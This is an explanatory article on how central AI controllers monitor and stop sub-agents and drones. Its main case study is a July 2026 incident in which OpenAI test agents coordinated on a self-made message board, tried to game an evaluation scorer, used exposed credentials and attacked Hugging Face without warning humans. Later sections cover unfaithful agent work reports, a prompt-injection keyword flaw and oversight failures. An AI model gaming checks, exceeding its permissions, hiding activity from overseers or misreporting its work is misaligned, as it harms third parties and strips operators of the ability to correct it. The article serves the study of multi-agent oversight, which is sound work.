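# Can a central AI still direct its sub-agents once they turn destructive?

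## Central controllers and the machines under them

A central controller assigns work to other machines and directs them while they do it. The controller is usually an AI, sometimes working with human operators, and the machines under it may be software agents, drones or robots. Designers give these machines some freedom because a controller could not keep up if it had to make every small decision for a thousand of them. That freedom also lets the machines do damage that no one in charge asked for, or far more than they asked for. The question is then how well the controller can still monitor the machines, predict what they will do next, redirect them, or shut them down.

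For agents that run on language models, the question became practical in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents, some of them directing the rest, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Matt Chessen of the research institute RAND told CBS News (*What is an "AI swarm"*) that such swarms can already do more than people can monitor, supervise and evaluate. Large hierarchies of agents are still unusual, though. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that organisations rarely connect agents together by design. The main exception was programming, where commercial coding tools already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel.

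### Terms

In the definition Reid and colleagues use, an AI agent is a language model plus software that lets it repeatedly plan a step, act with the available tools, and observe the outcome. Each running copy is an *instance* with its own context, even if thousands share one specification. Agents form a *multi-agent system* once they can affect each other's actions or knowledge.

The *centre* is the controller that assigns work to the other machines and has the job of directing them. It can be an AI alone or an AI with human operators. A *subordinate* is any machine that takes work from a centre and chooses some of its own actions. A drone that finds its own way round an obstacle is a subordinate, unlike a remote-controlled toy car. A *sub-agent* is a subordinate that is a software agent running on a language model.

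Agents can also direct other agents. An *orchestrator* is an agent that somebody set up to split a task and hand the parts to sub-agents. A *coordinator* directs its peers although nobody gave it that role. Operators know where their orchestrator is and can send it new instructions, but they may have to discover that a coordinator exists before they can do the same with it.

*Steering* a subordinate means changing what it does while it keeps running. *Stopping* it means ending its activity, whether it complies or has to be forced. A subordinate has *turned destructive* when it causes serious damage, whether by going further than an order intended, deviating from the order, copying its peers or obeying an outsider.

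### Three arrangements

The simplest arrangement puts one orchestrator directly over all its sub-agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, uses this arrangement for a "dynamic workflow". Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains that the Claude model writes a script and a separate program executes it. The script launches the sub-agents, collects their results and determines what runs next. A run uses dozens to hundreds of sub-agents, with a limit of 1,000. By default at most 16 work at the same time, though a user can raise that to 256. Part of the orchestrator is therefore ordinary code that follows a plan the AI wrote in advance. A user can read the plan before the run starts, and the script cannot depart from it.

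Larger jobs call for managers between the central controller and the workers. Cursor, another maker of programming tools, had agents write a web browser, and its engineers adopted a hierarchy only after a flatter design had failed. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a first version in which equal agents coordinated through a shared file. Twenty of them slowed to the output of one to three, and they kept to small, safe changes because none took charge of the whole project. In the final version, a root planner is responsible for the entire job, subplanners take parts of it and can divide those further, and workers carry out single tasks. Each worker sends one report to the planner that assigned its task. Most runs peaked at several hundred agents, and the system ran for a week without human intervention, reaching about 1,000 saved code changes an hour.

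Cursor gave up some central control to get that speed. The root planner has no information about whether its tasks have been picked up, or by which agent. The engineers also removed a checkpoint for all finished work because hundreds of workers were waiting to get through it. Sharing information between branches caused other problems. The Decoder reported that in a later Cursor system, planners that had information about one another blocked each other with competing edits.

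In the third arrangement, peers work without an appointed leader and some of them start directing the others. Moore (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, calls these roles emergent rather than fixed. An agent may take the lead because it has the most information, and give it up when conditions change. The July attack is the clearest real case. OpenAI had meant its agents to work in isolation, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found one agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others.

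Real systems mix these forms. In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 agents running at once to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents could message others in their own group, and the company's staff directed them. The staff gave some groups versions of the problem that would yield a proof and others versions that would yield a disproof. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents over from other work and gave them that result. They used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to condense each group's best ideas and pass them on to the other groups. They also replaced the model inside the agents with a further-trained version during the effort.

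The agents were steered a good deal, but following what they were doing was presumably harder. They sent 2.7 million messages on the Navier–Stokes problem in the roughly 88 hours between the first launch and the answer, or about 500 a minute. OpenAI had monitoring in place throughout, but no human team can read that fast, so most of what the staff learned about the conversation must have come through other software.

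### Machines with bodies

Drone swarms follow the same pattern. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* describes a swarm as the software, firmware and hardware that let one operator control many craft. Chinese state media demonstrated the country's Atlas system in March 2026. Its command vehicle can control up to 96 drones, the combined load of two launch vehicles carrying 48 each, as the EurAsian Times (2026) reported. In January, Chinese state television had described a test in which a single soldier could control more than 200, according to the Asia Society (2026). These are claims by the builders and their government. DroneXL (2026) also cautions that "controlling" a swarm from one screen usually means supervising a mission rather than flying each aircraft.

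Entertainment fleets are far bigger. Udinmwen (2026), in *China’s latest drone spectacle transformed the night sky*, reported a show with 33,615 drones in the air at once. Show drones fly choreographed paths and make almost no decisions, so they barely count as subordinates. The event showed that one site can launch and track that many drones, but it is poor evidence that a centre could manage as many machines that make choices.

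The control problem changes in several ways when sub-agents are physical machines, beginning with the radio link. DroneXL reports that Russian jamming at first disabled 90% of Ukrainian drones. Builders responded with fibre-optic cables 10 to 20 kilometres long, onboard optical navigation, and algorithms that keep a swarm coordinated as its links fail. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) reports that engineers at the state-owned company CETC claim their 96-drone swarm can finish its mission together "even with zero signal". A swarm with that ability can also carry on when its own side's recall order fails to arrive.

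Stopping a physical machine can itself do harm, because a drone that loses power over a crowd falls on it. But a drone's battery also runs out. The drones in a 22,580-strong show in February 2026 could fly for 45 minutes, according to BGR's *China Shatters Another World Record With The Largest Drone Show Ever Performed*, so a drone of that type that ignored every order would still come down within an hour. A software agent has no battery to run out, so it runs until it finishes, fails, or reaches a limit that somebody set.

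The biggest difference between drones and software agents is how easily they can be copied. A bigger drone fleet needs factories, and an article in the Chinese military newspaper *PLA Daily*, summarised by the US Army War College, argued that victory through numbers depends on cost control, mass production and logistics. Someone with enough computing power can start another thousand software agents from the same specification almost at once, and any flaw in the specification goes into every copy. The result is *correlated failure*, in which many subordinates go wrong together because they share a model, a prompt or an environment. Reid and colleagues see no equivalent in a workforce of people who think independently. Drones with identical firmware can also fail this way.

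### A thousand machines and the control loop

A centre can direct 1,000 worker machines through 10 managers and 100 sub-managers, with no machine directing more than 10 others. An order from the centre then goes through three handovers before a worker acts on it. Part of what the centre intended may be lost at each handover, and this lost part is the *control loss*. Reports go back up through the same three steps and can lose detail too.

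Control over such a tree is a loop in which the centre observes, decides and issues a command, and the command then takes effect. Suppose one worker starts deleting files it should keep. Its sub-manager has to notice and tell the manager, the manager has to tell the centre, and the centre has to choose a response and send it back down, all while the worker keeps deleting files.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines loss of control, inside a company that uses AI agents for coding and research, as losing the reliable ability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt what the AI changes *in time* to prevent serious loss. Its analysis of a typical AI laboratory found that slow monitoring and slow intervention can make an otherwise valid command useless. Agents' processes may also keep running after a stop command is sent. In Claude Code, a stopped run stays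 on the display while any of its agents' processes are still alive, and a second stop command signals them again. Switching off the workflow feature does not affect a run already in progress.

A centre needs four abilities to work the loop. *Seeing* means finding out what the subordinates are doing. *Predicting* means foreseeing what they will do next, including how they will respond to an order. Steering and stopping are the other two. It is tempting to speak of "control" as one quantity that a centre has more or less of, but the abilities come apart in practice:

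- A user of a Claude Code workflow can open any sub-agent, read its prompt and recent actions, and stop it, or pause the run as a whole, but cannot give the run new instructions halfway through. Seeing and stopping remain without steering.
- Cursor's root planner can change the direction of the work by issuing new tasks, while it stays blind to which workers take them.
- The commander of a swarm that has lost all radio contact can neither see, steer nor stop it, and yet may predict it rather well if the drones hold to their mission.

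The abilities also depend on one another. A central controller that can stop any of its 1,000 machines still needs enough information about them to determine which to stop and when.

### How subordinates turn destructive

Sometimes a sub-agent causes trouble by following an order past the point where the central controller would have wanted it to stop. Lin describes a harmless example. When Cursor demanded that every code change be fully correct, worker agents left their own assignments to fix unrelated faults, and many worked on the same fault and got in each other's way. Lin found more generally that agents follow instructions "to the end, good or bad". Since the damage in such cases comes from obedience, a better order has a fair chance of stopping it.

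A sub-agent that pursues its goal literally is harder to correct, because it can meet the measure of success while missing its purpose. This happened in the July attack, which grew out of attempts to get a passing mark from an automated scorer on tasks that were often impossible. The central AI can issue a new goal, but that goal also needs a measure, and the sub-agent may again meet the measure and miss its purpose.

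Destructive behaviour can also spread from peer to peer. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them, and warn that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe together. According to Wijk and colleagues, over 90% of the 533 agents active on a shared message board during the July attack joined in. The example tree has 1,110 lines of command, but if its 1,000 workers can message one another freely, they also form 499,500 possible pairs. A centre that watches only its lines of command sees none of the traffic between them. Copying is easy to confuse with correlated failure, because in both cases many machines do the same wrong thing at about the same time. Cutting the links between workers stops a copied behaviour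 from spreading, but does not fix a flaw that every worker already has.

The remaining route is capture by an outsider, who gets the machines to act on instructions that the centre never gave. Claude Code provides a small example. Typing a certain keyword launches a workflow, and in earlier versions the keyword also worked when it appeared in outside text, such as a comment on a proposed code change that software had relayed into the conversation. Anthropic has since fixed this, and the tool now accepts the keyword only in a prompt the user types. How much an outsider gains depends on where in the tree the capture happens. Capturing a worker gives the outsider control of one machine, capturing a sub-manager gives control of 11, including its 10 workers, and capturing a manager gives control of a branch of 111. An outsider who captures the centre can send orders through the proper channels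 to all 1,110 subordinates.

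## Who directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's staff launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and could have ended their runs. Nobody took that control from them, but for several days hundreds of agents took up work that other agents had proposed. A few agents became coordinators. The most prominent, PHASEONE[big], handed out a large amount of work but neither started nor led the attack.

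Most of the evidence on how the agents directed one another comes from an investigation by Wijk and colleagues. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with access to more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They estimate that this material covers a bit over 90% of what the agents did on their message board between July 7 and July 13.

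Three people could not read all of that in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They often found these reviewing agents unreliable and warn that they may have exaggerated how well the attacking agents coordinated. This is a serious caveat for any conclusion about who directed whom.

OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. It chose the dates, removed details it considered commercially sensitive, and kept the effectiveness of its safeguards out of scope. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong called these terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that crash investigators get. The main source for the weeks before the attack and the days after it is OpenAI's own technical report, published on the same day,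 August 26.

### From isolated tests to a shared message board

On July 7, OpenAI resumed its runs of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Because the test measures full ability, OpenAI left out safeguards it uses in its products, including filters against dangerous cyber work and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI's first public statement, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, described the models as having "reduced cyber refusals".

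The missing safeguards probably mattered a lot. In a preliminary experiment after the attack, OpenAI found that models could become over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the software and standing instructions used in its commercial products. The number of agents that joined the attack is therefore weak evidence of how customers' agents would behave, but the case is better evidence of how agents direct one another once some of them have stopped following orders.

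About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to end up on the board when OpenAI let them work longer.

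OpenAI did not set out to create the message board. Its agents fetched software packages from a shared internal service, and some noticed that they could leave messages for each other there. Late on July 8, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 decided that its task was impossible and asked for ideas on the board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

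Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks without doing the tasks. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained this way, so they did not simply submit the answers. OpenAI was running no such check, and the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. None of the 1,200 agents knew this, and the people who did were not reading the board. The agents spent the next several days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

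### What PHASEONE[big] controlled

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. It named itself PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted the end of the name). PHASEONE10841 noted in its reasoning that the new agent could take over the research, and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. Nobody had appointed either agent to lead. In Moore's taxonomy, leadership passes to the agent with the most information, but here PHASEONE10841 gave its information to the agent with a large enough computing budget to keep working.

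PHASEONE[big] soon decided to delegate rather than "own everything". It divided the work into projects and assigned agents to each. Most of the projects aimed to make a false result look legitimate to the scorer. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports a total of 196 assignments in six workstreams.

On July 9, PHASEONE[big] sent about 20% of the assignments on the board. By July 11 its share had dropped to about 5%, as it became less active and other coordinators became busier. Wijk and colleagues treat these percentages as uncertain because they had to compare counts from two ways of identifying assignments. Even if the July 9 estimate is somewhat low, other agents sent most of that day's assignments.

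PHASEONE[big]'s own messages understate its reach because agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, the investigators found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. The figure counts agents that received work, whether or not they carried it out.

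The clearest case of an order passing down through several levels is the recruitment of volunteers for risky experiments. These experiments could help everyone learn how the scorer worked but might make the agent that ran them fail its own task. PHASEONE[big] often gave a long-running agent the job of finding volunteers, preferably agents that had almost used up their budgets. In one such project, it chose new owners for an idea that other agents had dropped and told them to recruit. The attempts on July 10 seem to have failed. Early on July 11, after getting help from several other agents, a recruit ran the experiment and sent back a small piece of information about the scorer.

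The purpose of that order survived two handovers, from PHASEONE[big] to a recruiter and from the recruiter to a volunteer. This one case doesn't show that control loss on the board was low in general. The investigators traced this project because it eventually produced something, and many other orders may have died out without leaving anything to trace.

Recruiters also pressured agents that hesitated. An agent called KAM1196A promised to run a risky experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that the result would "save hundreds" and asked it to honour its commitment. KAM1196A wrote that its gut feeling was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it seems to have decided to go ahead. The investigators could not confirm that it did.

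Agents that agreed to such requests may have given up little. Those that had already seen their answer believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and recruiters used this as an argument. Their willingness to volunteer is therefore weak evidence that they would have followed a coordinator if doing so had hurt their own task.

### The attack began elsewhere

PHASEONE10841, not its successor, had the idea of looking for a way into Hugging Face. On the morning of July 9, it found a restricted dataset there that it thought might be useful, and asked on the board whether anyone had login credentials. Some agents started to search. At about 09:40 UTC on July 10, an agent called 38148c found working credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet, and posted them for everyone. In its reasoning, 38148c mentioned needing to report to an agent called MARB051, so Wijk and colleagues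 think MARB051 had probably given it the job.

For most of that day the effort stayed small. At about 04:40 on July 11, 38148c found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose private data. Another agent repeated the method and posted its version. MARB051 then dropped its current project, sent an alert, and set up a place on the board to organise the attack.

The other agents switched within hours. When 38148c made its discovery, about 20% of the agents on the board had taken some part in the effort against Hugging Face. Participation was climbing fast by 06:00, and the most agents joined between 08:00 and 09:00. Among agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, the share eventually passed 90%, though some may have taken part only briefly. Agents that arrived later joined even faster. The investigators reconstructed most of these times, usually to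 within minutes, but a few could be off by hours.

Hugging Face's own records show the same jump, from 1,135 actions by the attackers on July 10 to 7,677 on July 11, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

At about 16:00 on July 11, an agent called JAN183411 was the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. It then became one of the main coordinators of the attack. With LILY and several other agents, it divided the work into "lanes" and assigned agents to them. By this time, most of the messages on the board were about Hugging Face.

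PHASEONE[big] had a minor role. It sent some assignments, mainly in case Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in its own test. The agents it sent to look found no connection, and it then appeared to stop pursuing the idea. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

The leading agents in the attack either made a technical breakthrough, as 38148c and JAN183411 did, or quickly organised work around one, as MARB051 did. The agent that had built the largest network of assignments two days earlier did not remain a leader in the new project. On this board, agents seem to have gained influence by having something others could use, and to have lost that influence when the others found something better.

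### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had their AI helpers examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason that appeared in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
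| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping its peers | 21 |

Only a quarter of the agents cited an assignment or a division of labour. Most appear to have joined because they had read about the breakthrough and thought it would help with a problem they already had. Nearly all of them were trying to get past the same imagined scorer, so one announcement could redirect hundreds of agents without individual orders.

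The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. The count may also understate the coordinators' influence. If an agent switched after reading MARB051's alert, it was responding to a coordinator, but the helpers might not have recorded this as an assignment.

The agents also influenced each other by example. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One wrote that its task was impossible, noted "peers doing it", and concluded that it should continue. In SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), Eric Wallace, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, says that agents with different tasks cooperated because they reasoned that helping the group could save everyone time. OpenAI's training, which had rewarded collaboration in some settings, may have encouraged this cooperation.

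Very few agents resisted. The investigators describe one that identified the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. They searched all the transcripts for agents that had considered warning a human and found between three and six, none of which sent a warning. Some thought that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating the group as the authority in place of the centre.

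### The agents' own rules

Hundreds of agents shared files and tools and got in each other's way, so they developed rules to limit the damage. An agent posted HOLD to ask others to leave something alone temporarily, STOP to call off work, and VETO to block a proposal. A shared file or project could have an *owner*, which had the final say over changes to it. The investigators counted 3,810 coordination messages like these up to July 13. Following the rules was voluntary. An agent that ignored a HOLD faced no penalty, and at least one agent complained that many others were ignoring them.

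In one case the rules worked well. A team of agents depended on a shared file that only its owner, agent B, was supposed to write to. The file disappeared and B stopped answering. Agent D had a copy, but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar emergency, tested its copy in the meantime, and then announced a countdown so that anyone could object. Nobody did, and D restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and paused its changes.

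A veto could also stop an agent from doing something it was ready to do. During the attack, one agent gained access to an email account and considered writing to a real researcher to ask for a dataset. It asked the board for consent or a veto. 38148c, whose discoveries had opened the way into Hugging Face, vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a person, and the first agent obeyed.

The same procedure failed when another agent rushed it. That agent posted a proposal with higher stakes, said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, and went ahead when nobody replied within about 40 seconds. This was too little time for the others to read the proposal and respond. Agent D had also treated silence as permission, but it had waited long enough for the others to object.

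All these rules depended on agents knowing who was writing to them. The board had no way to check this, so any agent could post under any name. On the morning of July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an action nobody wanted. A coordinator called CDA23 then began to sign its messages cryptographically. It kept one key secret and published a matching key, which others could use to check that a message came from whoever held the secret one.

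By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages between them. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had any right to give orders. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Signing started on July 13, so it cannot explain how the coordinators organised the attack two days earlier.

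### After the leading coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. They included all eleven agents that GPT-5.6 Sol had classified as the most important coordinators of the attack, though some of these may have stopped slightly earlier. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed the agents, since no one on the board had mentioned a shared deadline, but they do not know what that process was.

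This looks like a natural experiment in what happens when a swarm loses its coordinators. In the daily counts that noze reproduces, the attackers' actions fell from 7,677 on July 11 to 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13. That drop could support the view that the coordinators were essential.

Many ordinary agents disappeared as well as the coordinators, and a smaller group would have done less with or without leaders. The agents had also found little in the attack that helped with the scorer, so those that remained had less reason to continue. The figures are therefore consistent with the coordinators having mattered a great deal or hardly at all.

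Later events suggest that the attack could continue without the eleven coordinators. According to OpenAI's chronology, agents collected more of Hugging Face's credentials during the afternoon of July 12, entered its internal network at about 23:00, and copied private source code at 00:50 on July 13, almost a full day after those coordinators had gone. By July 13, CDA23 had become an important coordinator of an attack on OpenAI's own systems, and probably also of what remained of the attack on Hugging Face.

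Removing the leaders did not stop the attack, although it may have slowed it. The discoveries, credentials and tools were still on the board, where any remaining agent could use them. A cleaner test would remove only the coordinators and compare how much each remaining agent did before and after.

### What the human operators knew

OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem in late May, when an internal team observed an agent using an earlier message board and found agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes this as one of the signals the company missed.

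A stronger warning came on June 27, two weeks before the breach, when a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using an improvised message board, the same agents and channel later involved in the breach. The staff on call nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents kept going until their traffic knocked out the shared package service late on July 4. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline and on July 6 replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased every message on the old board. They also fixed the weaknesses they had found. But OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet recognize the significance of the agents' communication. They treated the event as a break-in to repair and let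 the tests resume the next day.

Agents had a new board by the afternoon of July 8, and PHASEONE10841 started another that night, which became more popular. Erasing the messages had not changed the model, which OpenAI had trained while agents were using the earlier board. PHASEONE10841 apparently worked out the idea again without knowing that other agents had done so a few hours before.

Hugging Face had much less information. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an AI-assisted anomaly-detection system revealed the intrusion, and that the company did not know which model was behind it. The company locked the agents out on July 13. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's reconstruction, in which the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC that day. One of the remaining agents mistook the loss of access for a busy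 server and decided to wait. Another told the board that its credentials no longer worked.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI still did not know its own agents were responsible when Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

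At 12:03 on July 19, an alert that agents were still attacking OpenAI's own systems finally led the company to act. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on July 21.

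Eleven days passed between the appearance of the new board and the first attempt to stop the runs. Hugging Face had no authority over the agents and did not know whose they were, but it had shut them out of its systems six days before OpenAI began to stop them. By July 23, OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down all work that used the internal model's family. On July 29, they found one more version still running.

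## What the centre can learn about its subordinates

OpenAI's staff could have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face at any time, but they did not know enough about the agents to see the need. They lacked what control theory, the branch of engineering that uses feedback to steer systems, calls observability. A system is *observable* if someone who knows how it works can calculate its internal state only from its outputs over a period of time. Rudolf Kalman introduced the idea in 1960.

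Suppose a worker deletes files every hour and the centre receives only the hourly total. In the first hour, the worker makes *a* deletions it was ordered to make and *b* it should not have made. A total of 12 could mean *a* = 12 and *b* = 0, or *a* = 2 and *b* = 10. If both numbers stay constant, every later total is also 12, and the centre can never tell which is true. If the wrongful deletions instead double every hour while the others stay constant, the first total is *a* + *b* and the second is *a* + 2*b*, so the difference is *b*. Totals of 12 and then 14 would mean two wrongful deletions in the first hour.

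The general test for linear systems works the same way. The state is a list of *n* numbers *x* that changes by the rule *x*(t+1) = *Ax*(t), and the centre sees *y*(t) = *Cx*(t), where *A* and *C* are matrices. The system is observable exactly when the rows of *C*, *CA*, and so on up to *CA*ⁿ⁻¹ give *n* independent equations. In the steady case the rows are (1, 1) and (1, 1), which give the same equation twice. In the doubling case they are (1, 1) and (1, 2), which are enough to solve for both unknowns.

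Nobody has equations like these for an agent that runs on a language model, and a destructive agent may also choose its outputs to mislead. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to such agents, but the reasoning behind it does. If a harmless subordinate and a destructive one would send the same reports, the centre cannot tell them apart by reading the reports more carefully and needs some other output.

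### What summaries leave out

A centre with 1,000 workers can't read everything they do. The risks Reid and colleagues list for such systems include overloaded oversight and messages between agents that people can no longer follow. The usual remedy is to have each level summarise for the level above.

Suppose a worker with orders to clear out old test files also deletes customer records. The worker's full record contains every command, but its report to the sub-manager, "cleanup finished, 400 files removed", leaves out the file names. The sub-manager combines ten such reports into "ten of ten tasks complete", which also leaves out the number of deletions. The manager then tells the centre that its branch is on schedule. All three reports are true, but the centre can't tell from the last one that customer records were deleted.

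Even a correct count of destructive workers leaves out nearly all the information the centre would need to act. If the centre learns only that 10 of its 1,000 workers are destructive, those 10 could be any of about 2.6 × 10²³ groups.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much an investigator loses when parts of the record are missing. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts marked which agent was responsible for each failure and at which step. An AI model then tried to find the same agent and step from records of varying completeness:

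| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task, the agents or the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the agents | 56% | 19% |
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Inputs matter because outputs show the sequence in which agents acted but not what information each agent had at the time. An agent that followed a bad instruction may produce the same outputs as one that ignored a good instruction. Chen and colleagues examined an older collection of 184 failures that preserved only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably assign responsibility in at least 21% of cases.

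Even with the full record, the model failed to find the right step in most runs. It was also told that the run had failed and given the correct answer to the task for comparison, and a centre in the middle of a job usually has neither piece of information. Without the correct answer, the model's accuracy on the full record dropped to 59% for identifying the agent and 26% for identifying the step.

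The coarsest summary records only whether the task succeeded or failed. *OrchestraBench* (2026) points out that a task sent to the wrong agent can still produce a plausible answer, with no sign of failure. A final success score then doesn't show which decision went wrong or how far the error spread.

A summary written by an agent also leaves out whatever the agent did not notice. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 41 runs, an agent had received this evidence as input but no agent mentioned it, so a centre that read only the agents' messages would not have seen it. An AI model annotated the runs, and the researchers have not yet compared its judgments with those of human annotators, so the exact shares could change.

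### Reports, peers and measurements

The easiest way to learn about a subordinate is to ask it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports that programming agents had given to real developers with the records of the work. They found that 37% of the reports contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. A typical report made several claims, and the records supported most individual claims.

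These were ordinary agents doing routine work. In a separate set of 339 faulty claims, which the agents had admitted after users challenged them, 69% overstated how well the task had gone. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" on a live service. It had relied on a real health check, but the check was of the older version, which was still running.

Reports from destructive sub-agents are likely to be less reliable. A sub-agent that exceeded its orders in good faith will report success, because by its own measure it succeeded. One with something to hide can send the same report a harmless sub-agent would, and asking it again gives the centre no independent check.

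Peers may know more, since they share files and messages with the subordinate in question, but they are no use as informants if they have joined in. No agent seems to have warned a human about the July attack. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation suggests this is because agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those with the most to report were also the most inclined to take part.

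Agents seldom report their peers' unintentional failures either. Something flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied. The agent at fault or its orchestrator did so in 17 runs, a tool or a verifier in 9, and another agent in 3.

The centre can also choose the wrong sub-agent as a checker. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes tests in which one of an orchestrator's four sub-agents pursued an attacker's goal. In one run, all four sub-agents ran the same model but were labelled as different tiers. The orchestrator made the sub-agent that had returned the risky answer its verifier, after another sub-agent had already delivered a complete check. In a different run, all four sub-agents answered, but the orchestrator left one answer out of the evidence it compared, so a warning in that answer would have had no effect.

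Large hierarchies rely on peers and middle managers by design. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), when A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B checks C's work and passes the proof up to A. In the example tree, the centre would know about its 1,000 workers only through checks by 100 sub-managers. A captured sub-manager could vouch for ten destructive workers.

The remaining option is to measure the effects directly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends evidence that does not depend on an agent's own account, such as database fields, comparisons of files before and after, and transaction receipts. For a drone, a radar track would provide such evidence, since it does not depend on the position the drone transmits. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion by its effects, without help from the agents.

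Effects do not always show who is responsible, and Hugging Face could not tell whose agents were involved. Radar can likewise show a drone's position without showing what it is about to attack. Some goals have no simple measurement. A centre can count the changes to a document, but no single test will establish that the document is now accurate.

A destructive subordinate can also tamper with the check. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that an agent may work towards the measure instead of the goal, alter what the check examines, or select evidence that makes a wrong action look right. As a defence, it proposes fixing the goal, the log and the source of the measurements before the work begins, wherever possible. Independent measurement is the best of the three sources for detecting a subordinate that lies, but only if the centre has decided in advance what to measure and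 keeps the instruments out of its subordinates' reach.

### A listener with four scouts

In practice a centre has to combine reports of uneven quality. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment on how well AI models do this. A model acting as the listener makes 10 to 15 scored decisions, such as which of two routes to take, in a world it cannot observe. Four scripted scouts report to it from different but overlapping parts of that world, so a false report will eventually contradict an honest one. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decision. Nobody tells the listener that any source might be unreliable.

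The researchers repeated the test with different rates of lying and compared the models with two simple policies. One averages all four reports regardless of contradictions, and the other drops the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. As the lying increased, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally came closer to the policy of dropping the liar.

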